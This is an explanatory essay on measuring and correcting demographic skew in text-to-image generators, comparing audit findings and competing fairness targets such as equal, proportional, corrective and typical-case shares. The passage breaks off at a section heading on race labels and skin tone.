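# Judging attempts to debias text-to-image models when people disagree about what is fair

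## How an image generator chooses whom to show when the prompt does not say

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Well-known examples are OpenAI's DALL·E and GPT Image series, Google's Gemini image models, Midjourney, and the Stable Diffusion and FLUX families, which anyone can download. People use them for advertisements, slides and stock photographs, and many of the pictures show people who do not exist. Since about 2022, researchers have been counting how often the models show different kinds of people. Developers have tried to change the mix, and critics have objected to both the original mix and the changes.

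Suppose someone enters the prompt "a CEO" 100 times. The prompt does not state the CEO's gender, skin tone or age, so the model has to fill them in for each picture. If 85 of the pictures show men and 15 show women, those shares are the model's output distribution for the prompt. A prompt is underspecified when it asks for a person without stating the trait in question, so "a female CEO" specifies gender but is still underspecified for skin tone and age.

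Only the distribution of a model's pictures can be lopsided, not a single picture of a male chief executive. The dispute is odd because ordinary users hardly ever see that distribution, since few people ask for the same picture 100 times.

### From words to a face

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, divides most current systems into three parts. A text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers (embeddings), with similar numbers for texts with related meanings. An image-generating network then uses the embeddings to produce a compressed image. In a diffusion model, the usual design among open models, this network starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of a few dozen steps, while the embeddings steer every step towards images that fit the words. Finally, a decoder expands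 the compressed image into a full-size picture.

Each run starts from new random noise, so the picture is a random draw. The odds come from training, and no step uses a statistic on how many chief executives are women. Some products work differently. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes the image generator in GPT-4o as autoregressive, which means that it produces an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before. Its sampling is also random, so it too has an output distribution.

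The skew starts with the training data. Text encoders learn from internet-scale collections, and if an encoder associates "doctor" mainly with men, Smith and colleagues argue, it has narrowed the range of likely pictures before the image network begins. The image network then tends to exaggerate what it has learned, an effect called amplification. In the survey's example, from Seshadri and colleagues (2024), the prompt "engineer" yielded about 10 percent women, although women made up 25 percent in the training data. A quarter women means odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a man, and squaring those odds gives 9 to 1, or 10 percent women. A process that leans towards the likelier option might have this effect, but nobody measured that mechanism. Some of the gap may also come from how researchers word their prompts. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases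 in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, point to earlier evidence that wording can cause amplification.

In commercial products, software often screens, expands or silently rewrites the prompt before it reaches the network. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* listed refusals by ChatGPT and automatic prompt classifiers among its safeguards. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that uses a reasoning model to "turn a basic prompt into a well-researched and thought-through final image". Such processing can make the people shown more or less varied, and the 2024 complaints about Google's Gemini arose from a deliberate push towards variety. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues left commercial systems out of their audit because vendors conceal such pre-prompting and can change it without notice. Anyone auditing a commercial product from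 outside can therefore measure only the combined effect of the network and the hidden processing.

### What recent audits found

The audits of 2022 and 2023 are dated because newer models have replaced the ones they tested. In *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) reviewed 36 early papers, 32 of them on gender. They also recount a finding that Stable Diffusion gave dark skin to over 80 percent of "inmates", when people of colour made up less than half of US prisoners. Audits still face a difficulty that Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues pointed out in *Stable Bias*: definitions of diversity rest on the social categories of living people, and a synthetic person belongs to none. "Percent men" in any audit therefore means the percentage of figures that a classifier or a human labeller took for men.

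Girrbach and colleagues ran the largest of the recent audits by number of images. They ran 3,217 gender-neutral prompts, such as "a person working as" followed by an occupation, 200 times each on five open models from the Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 families, and kept 2.29 million usable images. Gender was far more polarised in images of occupations than in those of everyday activities or objects. Most occupations produced almost only men. Construction jobs averaged about 1 percent women and nursing jobs about 96 percent. Each job seems to get one gender, which nearly everyone shown in it has, so the pattern is not simply a tilt towards men. For example, three of the five models showed dentists as mostly women, though women are about 40 percent of US dentists.

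OpenAI's figures fit that reading. For underspecified prompts about one person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", the company found 79 percent men in the GPT-4o generator, down from 86 percent in DALL·E 3. It ran each prompt 20 times, and only 46 percent of the prompts produced more than one gender. The generator's evenness score (Shannon entropy, 0 when everyone is alike and 1 for an even split) was 0.27, whereas a model that showed 79 percent men on every prompt would score about 0.74. The 79 percent is therefore an average over prompts that mostly come out all one way. The same generator produced 67 percent white people, against 90 percent for DALL·E 3, and neither model produced anyone classified as having "very dark" skin. OpenAI has since disclosed less. *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, reports how often unsafe images get past the filters but gives no demographic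 breakdown of the people shown.

The skew towards men did not shrink steadily with each release of Stable Diffusion. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested four generations of the model with 20 occupations, five phrasings and 8,000 images. From oldest to newest, the shares of men were 77.0, 77.3, 81.0 and 70.1 percent. Women are 48 percent of US scientists on the broad official count, but the models showed scientists as 82 to 99 percent male. The largest gap was for social workers in the second-oldest model, where women were 22 percent of the images and 82 percent of the workforce. An automatic classifier labelled the images and agreed with a human check on 48 of 50, a small check but good enough for gaps of this size. OpenAI's GPT-image-1 showed 68.5 percent men where the open models showed 84.5, but this comparison covers only five occupations with 20 images each, and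 Gupta and Brown rightly treat it as exploratory.

Commercial models do not even agree on the direction. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, ran four bare prompts 400 times each on GPT Image 1.5 and on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, as both stood in January 2026. Overall the OpenAI model produced 70.6 percent men and the Google model 93.7 percent women. The breakdown by prompt is odder still:

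| Prompt (followed by "photorealistic") | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| an individual | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| a person | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| someone | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Changing "a human being" to "someone" in the prompt shifts the OpenAI model's images from almost all men to mostly women, though most English speakers would treat the two as the same request. The classifier labeled about 96 percent of the people from both models as white. That is well above the 67 percent OpenAI reported for GPT-4o a year earlier, but the prompts differed, so the gap is not evidence that anything got worse.

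Wording matters about as much in the open models. Vandewiele and colleagues asked six of them for portraits of five hospital professions, 100 images per prompt, and labelled all 15,000 by hand. Every nurse was a woman. Three of the models showed only men as surgeons, but in FLUX.1-dev only 23 percent of surgeons were men. FLUX.1-dev showed a man in 67 percent of "corporate" portraits of surgeons and in 5 percent of "beautiful" ones. Wording had a milder effect in Midjourney. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), 82.1 percent of Midjourney's images showed men when the prompt named an occupation and 65.7 percent when it described the work instead. That test used one image per phrasing for each of 67 occupations, so it gives a rough average across jobs but can't show how often Midjourney depicts men in any one job.

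Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, found that more than two thirds of the images generated for the CEO prompt showed light skin and that darker tones were largely absent. They tested mostly older models, including DALL·E 2. Models also fill in traits other than gender and skin tone, such as attractiveness. Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, collected faces from 27 generators using prompts that never mentioned looks. For each of the 23 generators with enough rated images, human raters found the faces more attractive than photographs of real people.

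### Where developers can intervene

An intervention is any deliberate change to a model or its prompts meant to alter the output distribution. Smith and colleagues sort interventions by where the developer makes the change. Developers can change the prompt, as Nizam and Davis do, by using software to turn one request for a doctor into requests for doctors with light, medium and dark skin in chosen proportions. They can change the weights, the numbers a network learns in training, by retraining a small part of them until the outputs approach a chosen distribution. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) reports the best balance from retraining the text encoder alone. Developers can change the text embeddings by finding the direction that separates "man" from "woman" and removing it from the embedding of "surgeon". They can also steer the half-formed image towards one attribute or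 another during the denoising process, as *Fair Diffusion* (2023) and *FairGen* (2025) do.

The methods differ in how much computation they need and in who can use them. Adding words to a prompt needs no access to the model's internals, while retraining does. Steering the denoising avoids retraining but makes each image slower to produce. Most of the methods need someone to specify what share of the images should show each group. The ethics statement in *FairGen* leaves the meaning of a fair distribution out of scope because it may depend on the use, and offers a way to reach any distribution that someone considers fair. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* likewise presents it as an advantage that users can set the target distribution for a given prompt. This is a reasonable division of labour for engineers, but it means that a method can reach its target exactly and still leave open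 whether the target was the right one.

### Bias, fairness and the argument about standards

Smith and colleagues complain that researchers often conflate bias and fairness. They use "bias" to mean a measured disparity, such as 93.7 percent women in response to prompts that do not mention gender. Fairness is a judgement about whether the shares are what they ought to be, which counting more images cannot determine.

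The distinction is easy to lose because a measurement often has a target built in. Gupta and Brown score each occupation by its distance from an even split and by its distance from US workforce figures. For pilots, the three older Stable Diffusion models showed 80 to 88 percent men and the newest showed 98 percent, which Gupta and Brown call a notable regression. It is one when measured from an even split. But 91 percent of US pilots are men, so the older models missed the workforce figure by 3 to 11 points and the newest misses it by 7. By that measure, it is hard to say whether anything got worse. The CEO prompt raises the same difficulty. Women held 31 percent of US chief executive jobs in 2023, so a model that showed exactly 31 percent women would match the workforce but fall 19 points short of an even split.

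From here it is a short way to a general argument against the prospects of debiasing. In numbered steps:

1. To say that an intervention worked, one needs a standard for what the outputs should look like.
2. People hold different standards, such as equal shares or shares that copy the workforce, and none of them has general acceptance.
3. No set of outputs can meet all of these standards at once.
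4. So every intervention fails by some standard, and will draw criticism.
5. So nobody can judge an intervention until people agree on a standard.

People who build and test these systems already accept much of the second step. *Fair Diffusion* adopts equal shares as its working definition of fairness but concedes that no universal definition is available. Nizam and Davis write that stakeholders "may reasonably disagree" about the right target. OpenAI says that its own figures do not imply a single "correct" balance.

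Steps 4 and 5 both begin with "so", but they draw different conclusions, and step 5 is not just a stronger version of step 4. Step 4 is about failure and complaint. It needs evidence that people hold the conflicting standards, and a proof that the standards conflict by more than the error their holders would forgive. It also needs some reason to think that those who lose out will notice and object, which depends more on psychology and politics than on arithmetic.

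Step 5 is about whether a verdict is possible at all, and no number of complaints can establish that. It depends on the principle that a standard must have general agreement before anyone can use it to judge. The first step does not supply this principle, since it requires a standard but not one that everyone shares. Someone could therefore accept that every intervention will anger somebody and still deny that interventions are beyond judgement. If the principle holds, however, even an intervention that nobody complained about would lack a verdict for as long as people disagreed about what it was supposed to achieve.

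## Four answers to the question of who should appear

People's standards for a model's outputs need exact definitions before anyone can test whether they really conflict. Four of these standards are targets, meaning that each specifies the distribution of outputs a model should produce for a given prompt. Another standard, performance parity, concerns how well a model draws different groups of people, and doesn't specify how often each group should appear.

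### Ten pictures of a chief executive

Richter, Krügel and Uhl (2026) compare standards in *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* by imagining a request for ten pictures of CEOs. The ten pictures represent the proportions of women and men a model would show over many runs. About 10 percent of chief executives in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue, are women.

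Suppose that a trait divides people into K groups, and that group i makes up a share r_i of the real people in a role. A target gives each group a share q_i of the pictures, and these shares add up to 1. The targets differ in the rule for q_i:

| Target | Rule | Women among ten CEOs |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional representation | q_i = r_i for every group | 1 |
| Equal representation | q_i = 1/K for every group | 5 |
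| Corrective over-representation | for an under-represented group, q_i exceeds both r_i and 1/K | 6 to 10 |
| Typical-case representation | q_i = 1 for the largest group and 0 for the others | 0 |

The corrective target is a range because correction does not require a specific amount. Richter and colleagues use ten women out of ten in their example, but seven would also qualify. They call this target "substantive equality", which can be confusing because some of the legal scholars they cite use the term differently and warn against equating it with affirmative action.

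The proportional answer depends on who counts as a CEO. Langston (2015), a news report on image-search research, put women at 27 percent of all US chief executives, and by 2023 their share was 31 percent. If "CEO" covers everyone with the title, not just the heads of giant companies, the proportional target is three women. The other rows of the table don't change, because men are the majority either way.

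### Drawing everyone equally well

Performance parity requires images to be equally good and to match the prompt equally well for every group. To test this for chief executives, an evaluator would prompt the model many times each for "a female CEO" and "a male CEO" and compare the results. A model that produced ten men for the prompt "a CEO" could still pass if it drew women equally well on request. Smith and colleagues list several ways to measure the gap, such as automatic scores for how well a picture matches its description. They also cite a failure from earlier work, in which a generator produced people with white torsos and Black limbs.

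A group can be well represented in number and still be portrayed poorly, and some of the clearest evidence for this predates image generators. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, took the top eight pictures of men and the top eight of women from Google's results for each of 45 occupations. Online workers then rated the person in each picture on adjectives such as "professional" and "inappropriate". They rated people whose gender matched the occupation's majority as more professional, competent and trustworthy, and as less inappropriate. Kay and colleagues call this the "sexy construction worker problem", after the many pictures of women who were plainly only posing as construction workers. They could not tell how much of the gap in ratings came from the pictures and how much from the raters' own stereotypes.

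A related complaint is that a model may depict one group with less variety than another. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, generated 1,000 faces per racial group with Stable Diffusion XL and measured how similar the faces within each group were. White faces varied most and Middle Eastern faces least, and all the Middle Eastern men in a sample they inspected had beards. Retraining on varied photographs lowered the average similarity of Middle Eastern faces from 0.61 to 0.41, on a scale where 1 means identical. Such retraining could leave the number of Middle Eastern people a model shows unchanged.

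Performance parity is attractive because supporters of any of the four targets can accept it. But it doesn't help anyone who objects that "a CEO" always comes out male, because it applies fully only once someone has named the group they want. Equal shares don't guarantee performance parity either, because, as Smith and colleagues point out, a model can produce an even split and still serve one group badly. For example, five women in swimwear and five men in suits would meet the equal target for CEOs.

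### The case for copying the world

Proportional representation has the advantage of being truthful, by a definition that Richter and colleagues borrow from earlier work on AI and lying: a system is truthful when its output corresponds to facts about the world. Someone who saw 100 generated Fortune 500 chief executives, ten of them women, would get an accurate idea of how many are women. Outsiders can also look up the target figure. In one early audit that Smith and colleagues recount, only 8 of 43 occupations fell within five percentage points of US workforce figures, so a model that met the target would already be a large change from what people have been getting.

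The usual objection to matching images to labour statistics is that the workforce is partly a product of exclusion. If boards passed over women for decades, a model that shows one woman in every ten chief executives reproduces the result and makes it look like the norm. Defenders can reply that describing a fact is not endorsing it, and that nobody calls a statistical office sexist for publishing the same count. This reply works better for a chart than for a picture, because a chart has a title and a date, while a picture of a male executive on a slide has no note explaining that it was sampled from a distribution matched to last year's labour statistics.

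The proportional target is harder to defend when the prompt is not a respectable job. AlDahoul and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion XL showed mostly Black people for "criminal" and no white people for "terrorist". Applying the target to these prompts would mean choosing a set of crime statistics, which reflect policing as well as crime, and making the model reproduce them. Few people who want images of CEOs to match real demographics are likely to want this. They could restrict the target to occupations, but they would need a reason other than fidelity.

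### The case for equal shares

Equal representation is based on what the prompt leaves unspecified. The words "a CEO" do not mention gender, so neither gender has a stronger claim to appear, and no group is treated as the default. This target needs no statistics, so it can be used for prompts such as "an intelligent person" or "a winner", for which no counts exist. When the language model in Nizam and Davis's prompt-rewriting tool finds no trustworthy figures for a prompt such as "a smiling person", the tool uses equal shares for six skin types unless the user chooses otherwise.

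However, equal shares ignore base rates, meaning how common each group is in the role. If five of ten pictured heads of large companies were women, the pictures would suggest that women had reached parity in that role. Someone campaigning for more women on boards might even prefer pictures that show the actual imbalance, since that is what they want to change. The mismatch can be larger for race. AlDahoul and colleagues aimed for equal shares of six racial groups, which gives each group 16.7 percent of the pictures regardless of its size.

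If viewers don't take stock pictures as evidence of who holds a job, the proportional target loses most of its point, and so does any argument for equal shares that relies on changing what people believe about an occupation. Supporters of equal shares have a stronger argument based on equal standing, which is that a woman who asks for a picture of a CEO should be as likely as a man to get someone like herself. This argument holds even if every viewer knows the true figures. But people would then have to accept a picture of the world that they know to be wrong, and whether equal standing justifies that is a question of value.

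### The case for overshooting

The reasoning behind corrective over-representation comes from affirmative action, the policy of favouring members of groups that have suffered exclusion. Richter and colleagues mention two philosophical defences of that policy. Judith Jarvis Thomson justified preferential hiring as compensation for past and present exclusion from workplaces. Thomas Nagel argued that such a policy can serve the common good "without doing violence to justice".

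Thomson's defence applies poorly to pictures. Preferential hiring gives a job to a real person, but a generated picture of a woman in a corner office gives nothing to the women whom boards passed over. Nagel's argument applies better, because pictures might serve the common good by changing what viewers expect of women or what girls aspire to. The case for the corrective target then depends on evidence about how pictures affect people. A paper on image generators that Richter and colleagues quote suggests more modestly that temporary over-representation, for instance in advertisements, could raise awareness of discrimination.

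The obvious worry is that the pictures mislead. If ten out of ten chief executives are women, viewers get a false impression from a company that decided what would be good for them to see. Supporters can answer that after years of seeing male executives in films and photographs, viewers may already underestimate the number of women, and pictures that overshoot could bring their estimate closer to the truth. This answer justifies overshooting only while people underestimate. The proposal therefore depends on the overshooting being temporary, and somebody would have to decide when to end it.

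### The case for the typical example

Typical-case representation shows the most common kind of person in a role, much as a children's dictionary illustrates "bird" with something like a sparrow, although penguins are birds too. On this view, the user wants a picture that others will recognise at a glance, and the most common kind of person is the safest choice. Richter and colleagues noticed this pattern in 14 percent of their respondents, who thought the pictures should show only the majority gender even though they knew that people of the other gender also held the role.

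Kay and colleagues showed people sets of eight image search results for an occupation, with altered gender proportions, and asked them to choose one picture to illustrate the occupation in a business presentation. People were more likely to choose pictures that matched the occupation's majority gender, even after allowing for how professional or attractive the person pictured looked. They also rated whole sets more highly when the sets leaned towards that gender. If a product's only job were to please the user, these results would favour the typical case.

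This rule leaves out everyone outside the largest group, so a group can hold 49 percent of the jobs and appear in none of the pictures. The rule is also unstable near the halfway mark. If women went from 51 to 49 percent of an occupation, the pictures would switch from all women to all men. The developer supplies millions of pictures and the minority is missing from all of them, so it is not enough of a defence that each user usually asks for only one picture, which has to show somebody. Viewers also don't need to see a man to recognise a chief executive, because they go mostly by the suit and the boardroom, and a woman can be shown with both.

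Image generators have tended to behave as if this were their target, showing nearly all nurses as women and nearly all builders as men. But they do not always get the typical person right. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports that 85 percent of Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers showed white men, although only 44.3 percent of US financial managers are men. Most people in that job are women, so the pictures missed the typical-case target for gender as well as the equal and proportional ones.

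### What pictures do to beliefs

Several of these arguments hold only if pictures influence what people think. Pictures do have this influence, but the effects researchers have measured so far are mostly small and short-term.

Kay and colleagues asked US participants what percentage of workers in various occupations were women. Two weeks later, the same people saw a set of search results with an altered gender mix for each occupation and immediately estimated again. Their first estimates were already good, with official statistics accounting for about 72 percent of the variation. Seeing the pictures moved their second estimates slightly towards the mix shown. The fitted coefficient was 0.07, so a set of pictures with 50 percent women instead of 10 percent raised the estimate by about 3 percentage points.

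In the CEO example, the same coefficient implies roughly that showing ten women in ten images, rather than one, would raise a viewer's estimate by about 6 points, while showing none would lower it by less than 1. So a single viewing does little of the harm that critics of the typical case fear or the good that supporters of correction hope for. Kay and colleagues suggest that the effects of repeated exposure might add up, as a theory about television predicts, but their experiment tested only one exposure.

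Glickman and Sharot directly tested how generated pictures affect people's judgments. On each of 100 trials, participants saw six real faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, three at a time for a second and a half, and repeated the task. They chose white men 32.4 percent of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2 percent after. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead chose white men 28.4 percent of the time before and 27.3 percent after.

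That shift is larger than the one in the search-results study, but the two studies measure different things. A person asked for the most likely candidate should pick the most common group every time, whatever its share. So picking white men 38 percent of the time doesn't mean believing that 38 percent of financial managers are white men. Glickman and Sharot themselves say the task has no definitive right answer.

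Associations can also grow stronger when people aren't asked about numbers. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered experiment (one whose plan is published in advance) with a nationally representative US sample. Of the 423 people who finished, some searched Google for pictures of 22 occupations each, some searched for written descriptions instead, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each search, participants rated which gender they associated with an occupation on a slider from −1 (women) to 1 (men).

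On average, the picture group's ratings were 0.06 further from the neutral midpoint than those of the other two groups, which hardly differed from each other. The gap was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", which scored −0.32 among people who had searched for text and −0.62 among those who had searched for pictures. Guilbeault and colleagues also found signs of stronger unconscious associations, some three days later, but they treat these results as only suggestive. Because participants chose their own pictures, the experiment compares searching for images with searching for text rather than one gender mix with another.

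AlDahoul and colleagues compared different mixes of generated faces. In one experiment, participants saw six pictures of an accountant, a mathematician or a tailor, then estimated the percentage of men in that occupation. The pictures showed either six men, generated by the ordinary model, or three men and three women, generated by a version retrained to produce equal shares. Another experiment did the same for race, with chefs, dietitians and journalists. Two more asked how many Middle Eastern men have beards and how many Middle Eastern women cover their heads. Separate groups of 135 people answered each question without seeing any pictures.

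The varied sets lowered all four estimates compared with the groups that saw no pictures. The uniform sets raised three of them and had no significant effect on the race question. Whether a label attributed the pictures to AI or to an artist made no difference. One reason for caution is that participants had to note details such as each person's race, gender or facial hair before giving their estimate, which must have made the study's purpose fairly easy to guess.

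A bigger difficulty is that AlDahoul and colleagues describe lower estimates as reduced bias without comparing them with the true percentages. Suppose 60 percent of the people in an occupation are men and participants guess 60 percent. If a varied set of pictures lowers their guess to 50 percent, their beliefs have become less accurate, but the change would count as reduced bias. That description suits someone who wants to weaken the link between men and the job, but someone who wants people to know the facts would need the comparison with the true percentages.

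### Which targets the evidence helps

All of these experiments count against indifference. Pictures shift people's beliefs towards what they show, so a developer who leaves the output distribution alone still influences people. The experiments also give anyone who cares about accurate beliefs a reason to doubt the typical-case target, because pictures that exaggerate a majority tend to make people overestimate it.

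Pictures that match the real proportions are the best means to accurate beliefs only for people whose beliefs are already roughly accurate. People who are some way off may need pictures that overshoot. Glickman and Sharot's results lend some support to the proportional target, though they come from a task of judging moving dots. People who worked alongside an accurate algorithm became more accurate themselves, with their average error falling from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points.

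Accuracy can support either of two targets for pictures of CEOs, depending on whom the word "CEO" refers to. Participants in the experiment by Richter and colleagues guessed on average that 20 percent of CEOs were women. If "CEO" means any US chief executive, the true figure is 31 percent, so the guess is too low and corrective pictures would improve it. There would be little danger of overshooting, since by the coefficient from the search-results study, even showing ten women out of ten would raise the guess by only about 5 points compared with accurate pictures. If "CEO" means the head of a Fortune 500 company, the guess is already twice the true figure, and the same pictures would make it worse.

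None of the experiments can determine whether the pictures should aim to give people accurate beliefs. A person may care more about loosening the association between men and authority, or about giving the user a recognisable picture, and could accept every number above without changing their mind. The corrective target also needs evidence that the pictures change whom people hire or which careers they choose, which none of these studies measured.

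### The targets that researchers assume

In a 2015 University of Washington press release, Munson, one of the researchers behind the search-results study, hoped that designers would at least be "making conscious choices". His paper with Kay and Matuszek had set out three options for search engines: exaggerating stereotypes, matching reality or balancing the genders. It described the advantages and drawbacks of each without recommending one. Much of the later research on image generators adopts one of these options with little explanation.

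Smith and colleagues, who surveyed the field, find that precise ideals, such as an even gender split, go "largely undefended". They want researchers to say why they chose a target and what they give up by choosing it, and they object to treating either equal shares or workforce figures as a universal ideal without explanation. AlDahoul and colleagues offer little defence of their target. They call equal shares "perhaps the most intuitive target distribution" and move on to the engineering, although they add that their method works for any target. *Ethical-Lens*, a system for curbing harmful uses of open image models, defines bias with an example of discrimination in which too many of the doctors are male. The definition names no population for comparison, so it seems to assume an even split.

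Richter and colleagues sort earlier papers by the target they use. One group, which includes studies of anaesthetists and of Australian pharmacists, treats departures from labour statistics or professional registers as bias. Another measures the distance from equal shares, such as 0.5 for each gender or 0.1 for each of ten skin tones. The choice of equal shares is partly practical, and this does not show that they are fair. Papers on facial expressions or on where people stand in a scene, for example, use an even split because no workforce table covers these features.

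The choice of standard can reverse the verdict on a model. AlDahoul and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures of pilots with the ordinary Stable Diffusion XL, and 0.5 percent of them showed women. Their retrained version brought the share close to half, which is a success if the standard is equal representation. But women are about 9 percent of US pilots, so the original model was between 8 and 9 points from the workforce figure and the retrained one was about 41 points from it. Measured against labour statistics, the retrained model is much worse than the original.

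Nizam and Davis make the assumption explicit by having the user declare a target before any pictures are generated. They criticise earlier prompt-based tools for building in one fixed idea of fairness that users can't easily inspect. Their score for skin-tone targets is the sum of the squared differences between the shares in the model's pictures and the shares the user asked for, so 0 is a perfect match. If the same formula is applied to gender, ten pictures of CEOs that include five women score 0 against a target of equal shares and 0.32 against a target of one woman in ten.

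Two of the four targets, corrective and typical-case representation, are almost absent from this research. Smith and colleagues' scheme for classifying fairness standards includes equal shares, proportional shares and performance parity, but neither of these two. Richter and colleagues found no image-generation studies that use the corrective target as a benchmark. A model designed to show eight women among ten CEOs would fail tests for both equal and proportional shares, even if it did exactly what its developer thought was right.

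## Which groups, which population and how many images

Two people can both want equal shares and still want different pictures, because they may disagree about which groups should have equal shares. People who want pictures to match the real world also have to choose the groups, as well as which population to match. Both approaches require deciding which pictures to count together, since the mix of groups in the four pictures on one user's screen may differ greatly from the mix in the million that a company produces in a day.

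### Equal shares among which groups

Suppose everyone agrees on equal shares by race for the prompt "a CEO". The share of white chief executives then depends on how finely the list divides everybody else:

| List of groups | White share |
|---|---|
| White, non-white | 50% |
| White, Black, Indian, Asian | 25% |
| White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern, Latino | 14.3% |

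Researchers use both of the longer lists. The four groups appear in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020), a test of software that guesses gender from faces. The seven come from *FairFace* (2019), for which Kärkkäinen and Joo collected 108,501 photographs of faces, mostly from Flickr, because existing collections were overwhelmingly white. They started from the US census categories and split off Middle Eastern, Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian groups. They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few photographs of them, so anyone who uses this list as a target of equal shares gives Native Americans a share of zero.

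Shen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, merged the FairFace groups into four because their classifiers struggled to tell some of them apart. One of the four combines white, Middle Eastern and Latino people and gets 25 percent of the pictures. A model would score the same whether that quarter showed only white people or none at all.

The number of groups also affects how bad a score looks. Shen and colleagues measure bias as the average gap between the shares of each pair of groups, so the worst possible score is 1 with two groups, 0.5 with four and 0.25 with eight. Before any intervention, Stable Diffusion scored 0.67 on gender (two groups), 0.42 on race (four) and 0.21 on the combinations of gender and race (eight). The combinations had the lowest raw score, but they and race both reached 84 percent of the worst possible score, compared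 with 67 percent for gender.

Probability theory has a similar problem with the principle of indifference, which gives every option the same probability when there is no known reason to favour one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* uses the example of a book whose cover nobody has seen. If the options are "red" and "not red", red gets a probability of one half. By the same reasoning, green, yellow and blue also get one half each. The probabilities of the four colours then add up to 2, but those of exclusive options can't add up to more than 1. John Maynard Keynes, who named the principle, wanted to restrict it to a finite list of options that can't be split further.

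Groups of people fail that test because they can be subdivided. "Asian" splits into East Asian and Southeast Asian, "East Asian" into Korean, Japanese and others, and so on down to individuals. If every real chief executive then gets an equal share, equal representation becomes proportional to each group's numbers among chief executives.

The analogy with probability is limited, because conflicting answers about the book contradict each other, whereas a developer chooses a target and may have good reasons for preferring one list. A decent reason would be that the list names the groups employers have long shut out, but that leads to different lists in different countries. None of the lists above includes caste, which matters a great deal in India.

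### Balanced on each trait, with people missing

Even a settled list of groups leaves open whether the shares must balance for one trait at a time or for traits in combination. Here are 100 imaginary pictures of chief executives:

| | Light skin | Dark skin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Men | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If half the images in a set show light-skinned women and half show dark-skinned men, separate audits of gender and skin tone would both find a perfect balance, even though the set contains no dark-skinned women or light-skinned men. Researchers call groups that combine several traits intersectional.

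Shen and colleagues saw the same risk when they tried to make 25 percent of the people in their pictures old, which they defined as about 40 and over. A model could have reached that figure by making the Black men old and the white women young, so they applied the target separately within each combination of gender and race. On average, 24.8 percent of the people in the resulting pictures were old.

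A more general response comes from Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*. Their measure, MPR for short, compares generated pictures with a reference set that has the desired mix of people. It works through a collection C of yes-or-no questions about the person shown, and reports the largest gap that any of them reveals:

MPR = the maximum, over all questions c in C, of | average of c in the generated pictures − average of c in the reference set |

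In the version that suits the table above, "yes" counts as +1 and "no" as −1. In this example, the reference set has 25 people in each of the four cells. If C contains only questions about a single trait, such as "is this a woman?", the generated pictures and the reference set both average 0, so the MPR is 0. If C also contains questions that combine two traits, such as "is this a light-skinned woman or a dark-skinned man?", the MPR rises to 1, because the answer is yes for all the generated pictures, which average +1, but for only half of the reference set, which averages 0.

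Jung and colleagues' results show this difference. They tested several interventions on jobs such as chef, nurse and taxi driver, including Fair Diffusion, which they set up to correct gender alone. It cut the MPR for gender by 77 percent, from 1.18 to 0.27, but the MPR for gender, age and race together by only 30 percent, from 1.89 to 1.32. Their own retraining method lowered the two figures to 0.08 and 0.25, but it had an advantage because they trained the model on the same measure they used to judge it.

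Nobody can balance every combination of attributes. With 27 attributes there are more than 7 billion intersectional groups, and an auditor would need about as many images to check them. In such cases, Jung and colleagues suggest using simpler questions that combine fewer attributes at a time, but these can miss gaps in combinations of more attributes. For example, a set with equal numbers of young light-skinned men, young dark-skinned women, old light-skinned women and old dark-skinned men is balanced for every pair of attributes but contains no old dark-skinned women.

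Cheng, Ruess and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs*, also consider only pairs, and require only that every pair of values appear at least once. GLM-4, a system from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, failed to meet even this requirement. They repeatedly asked it for a series of 80 pictures of "a successful person", each different from the earlier ones. Every series covered less than 40 percent of the possible pairs of values for gender, demographic group, occupation and body size, and most stopped adding new pairs after about 25 pictures.

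Users of MPR have to choose the reference set themselves, which Jung and colleagues call a main challenge. They usually use the test portion of FairFace, which they describe as balanced for gender, age and race. But that portion has 813 Middle Eastern men and 396 Middle Eastern women, according to the counts in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*. A generator that copied it exactly would get a perfect score while showing about twice as many Middle Eastern men as women.

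Some groups are hard to show in an image. For the prompt "a photo of a person with a disability", Jung and colleagues used US health statistics as their reference and found that Stable Diffusion models showed too many wheelchair users. That is a fair complaint, but a cognitive or hearing impairment often isn't visible in a portrait, so a set of images could include such people in the right proportion without any viewer or classifier being able to tell.

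### Race labels and skin tone

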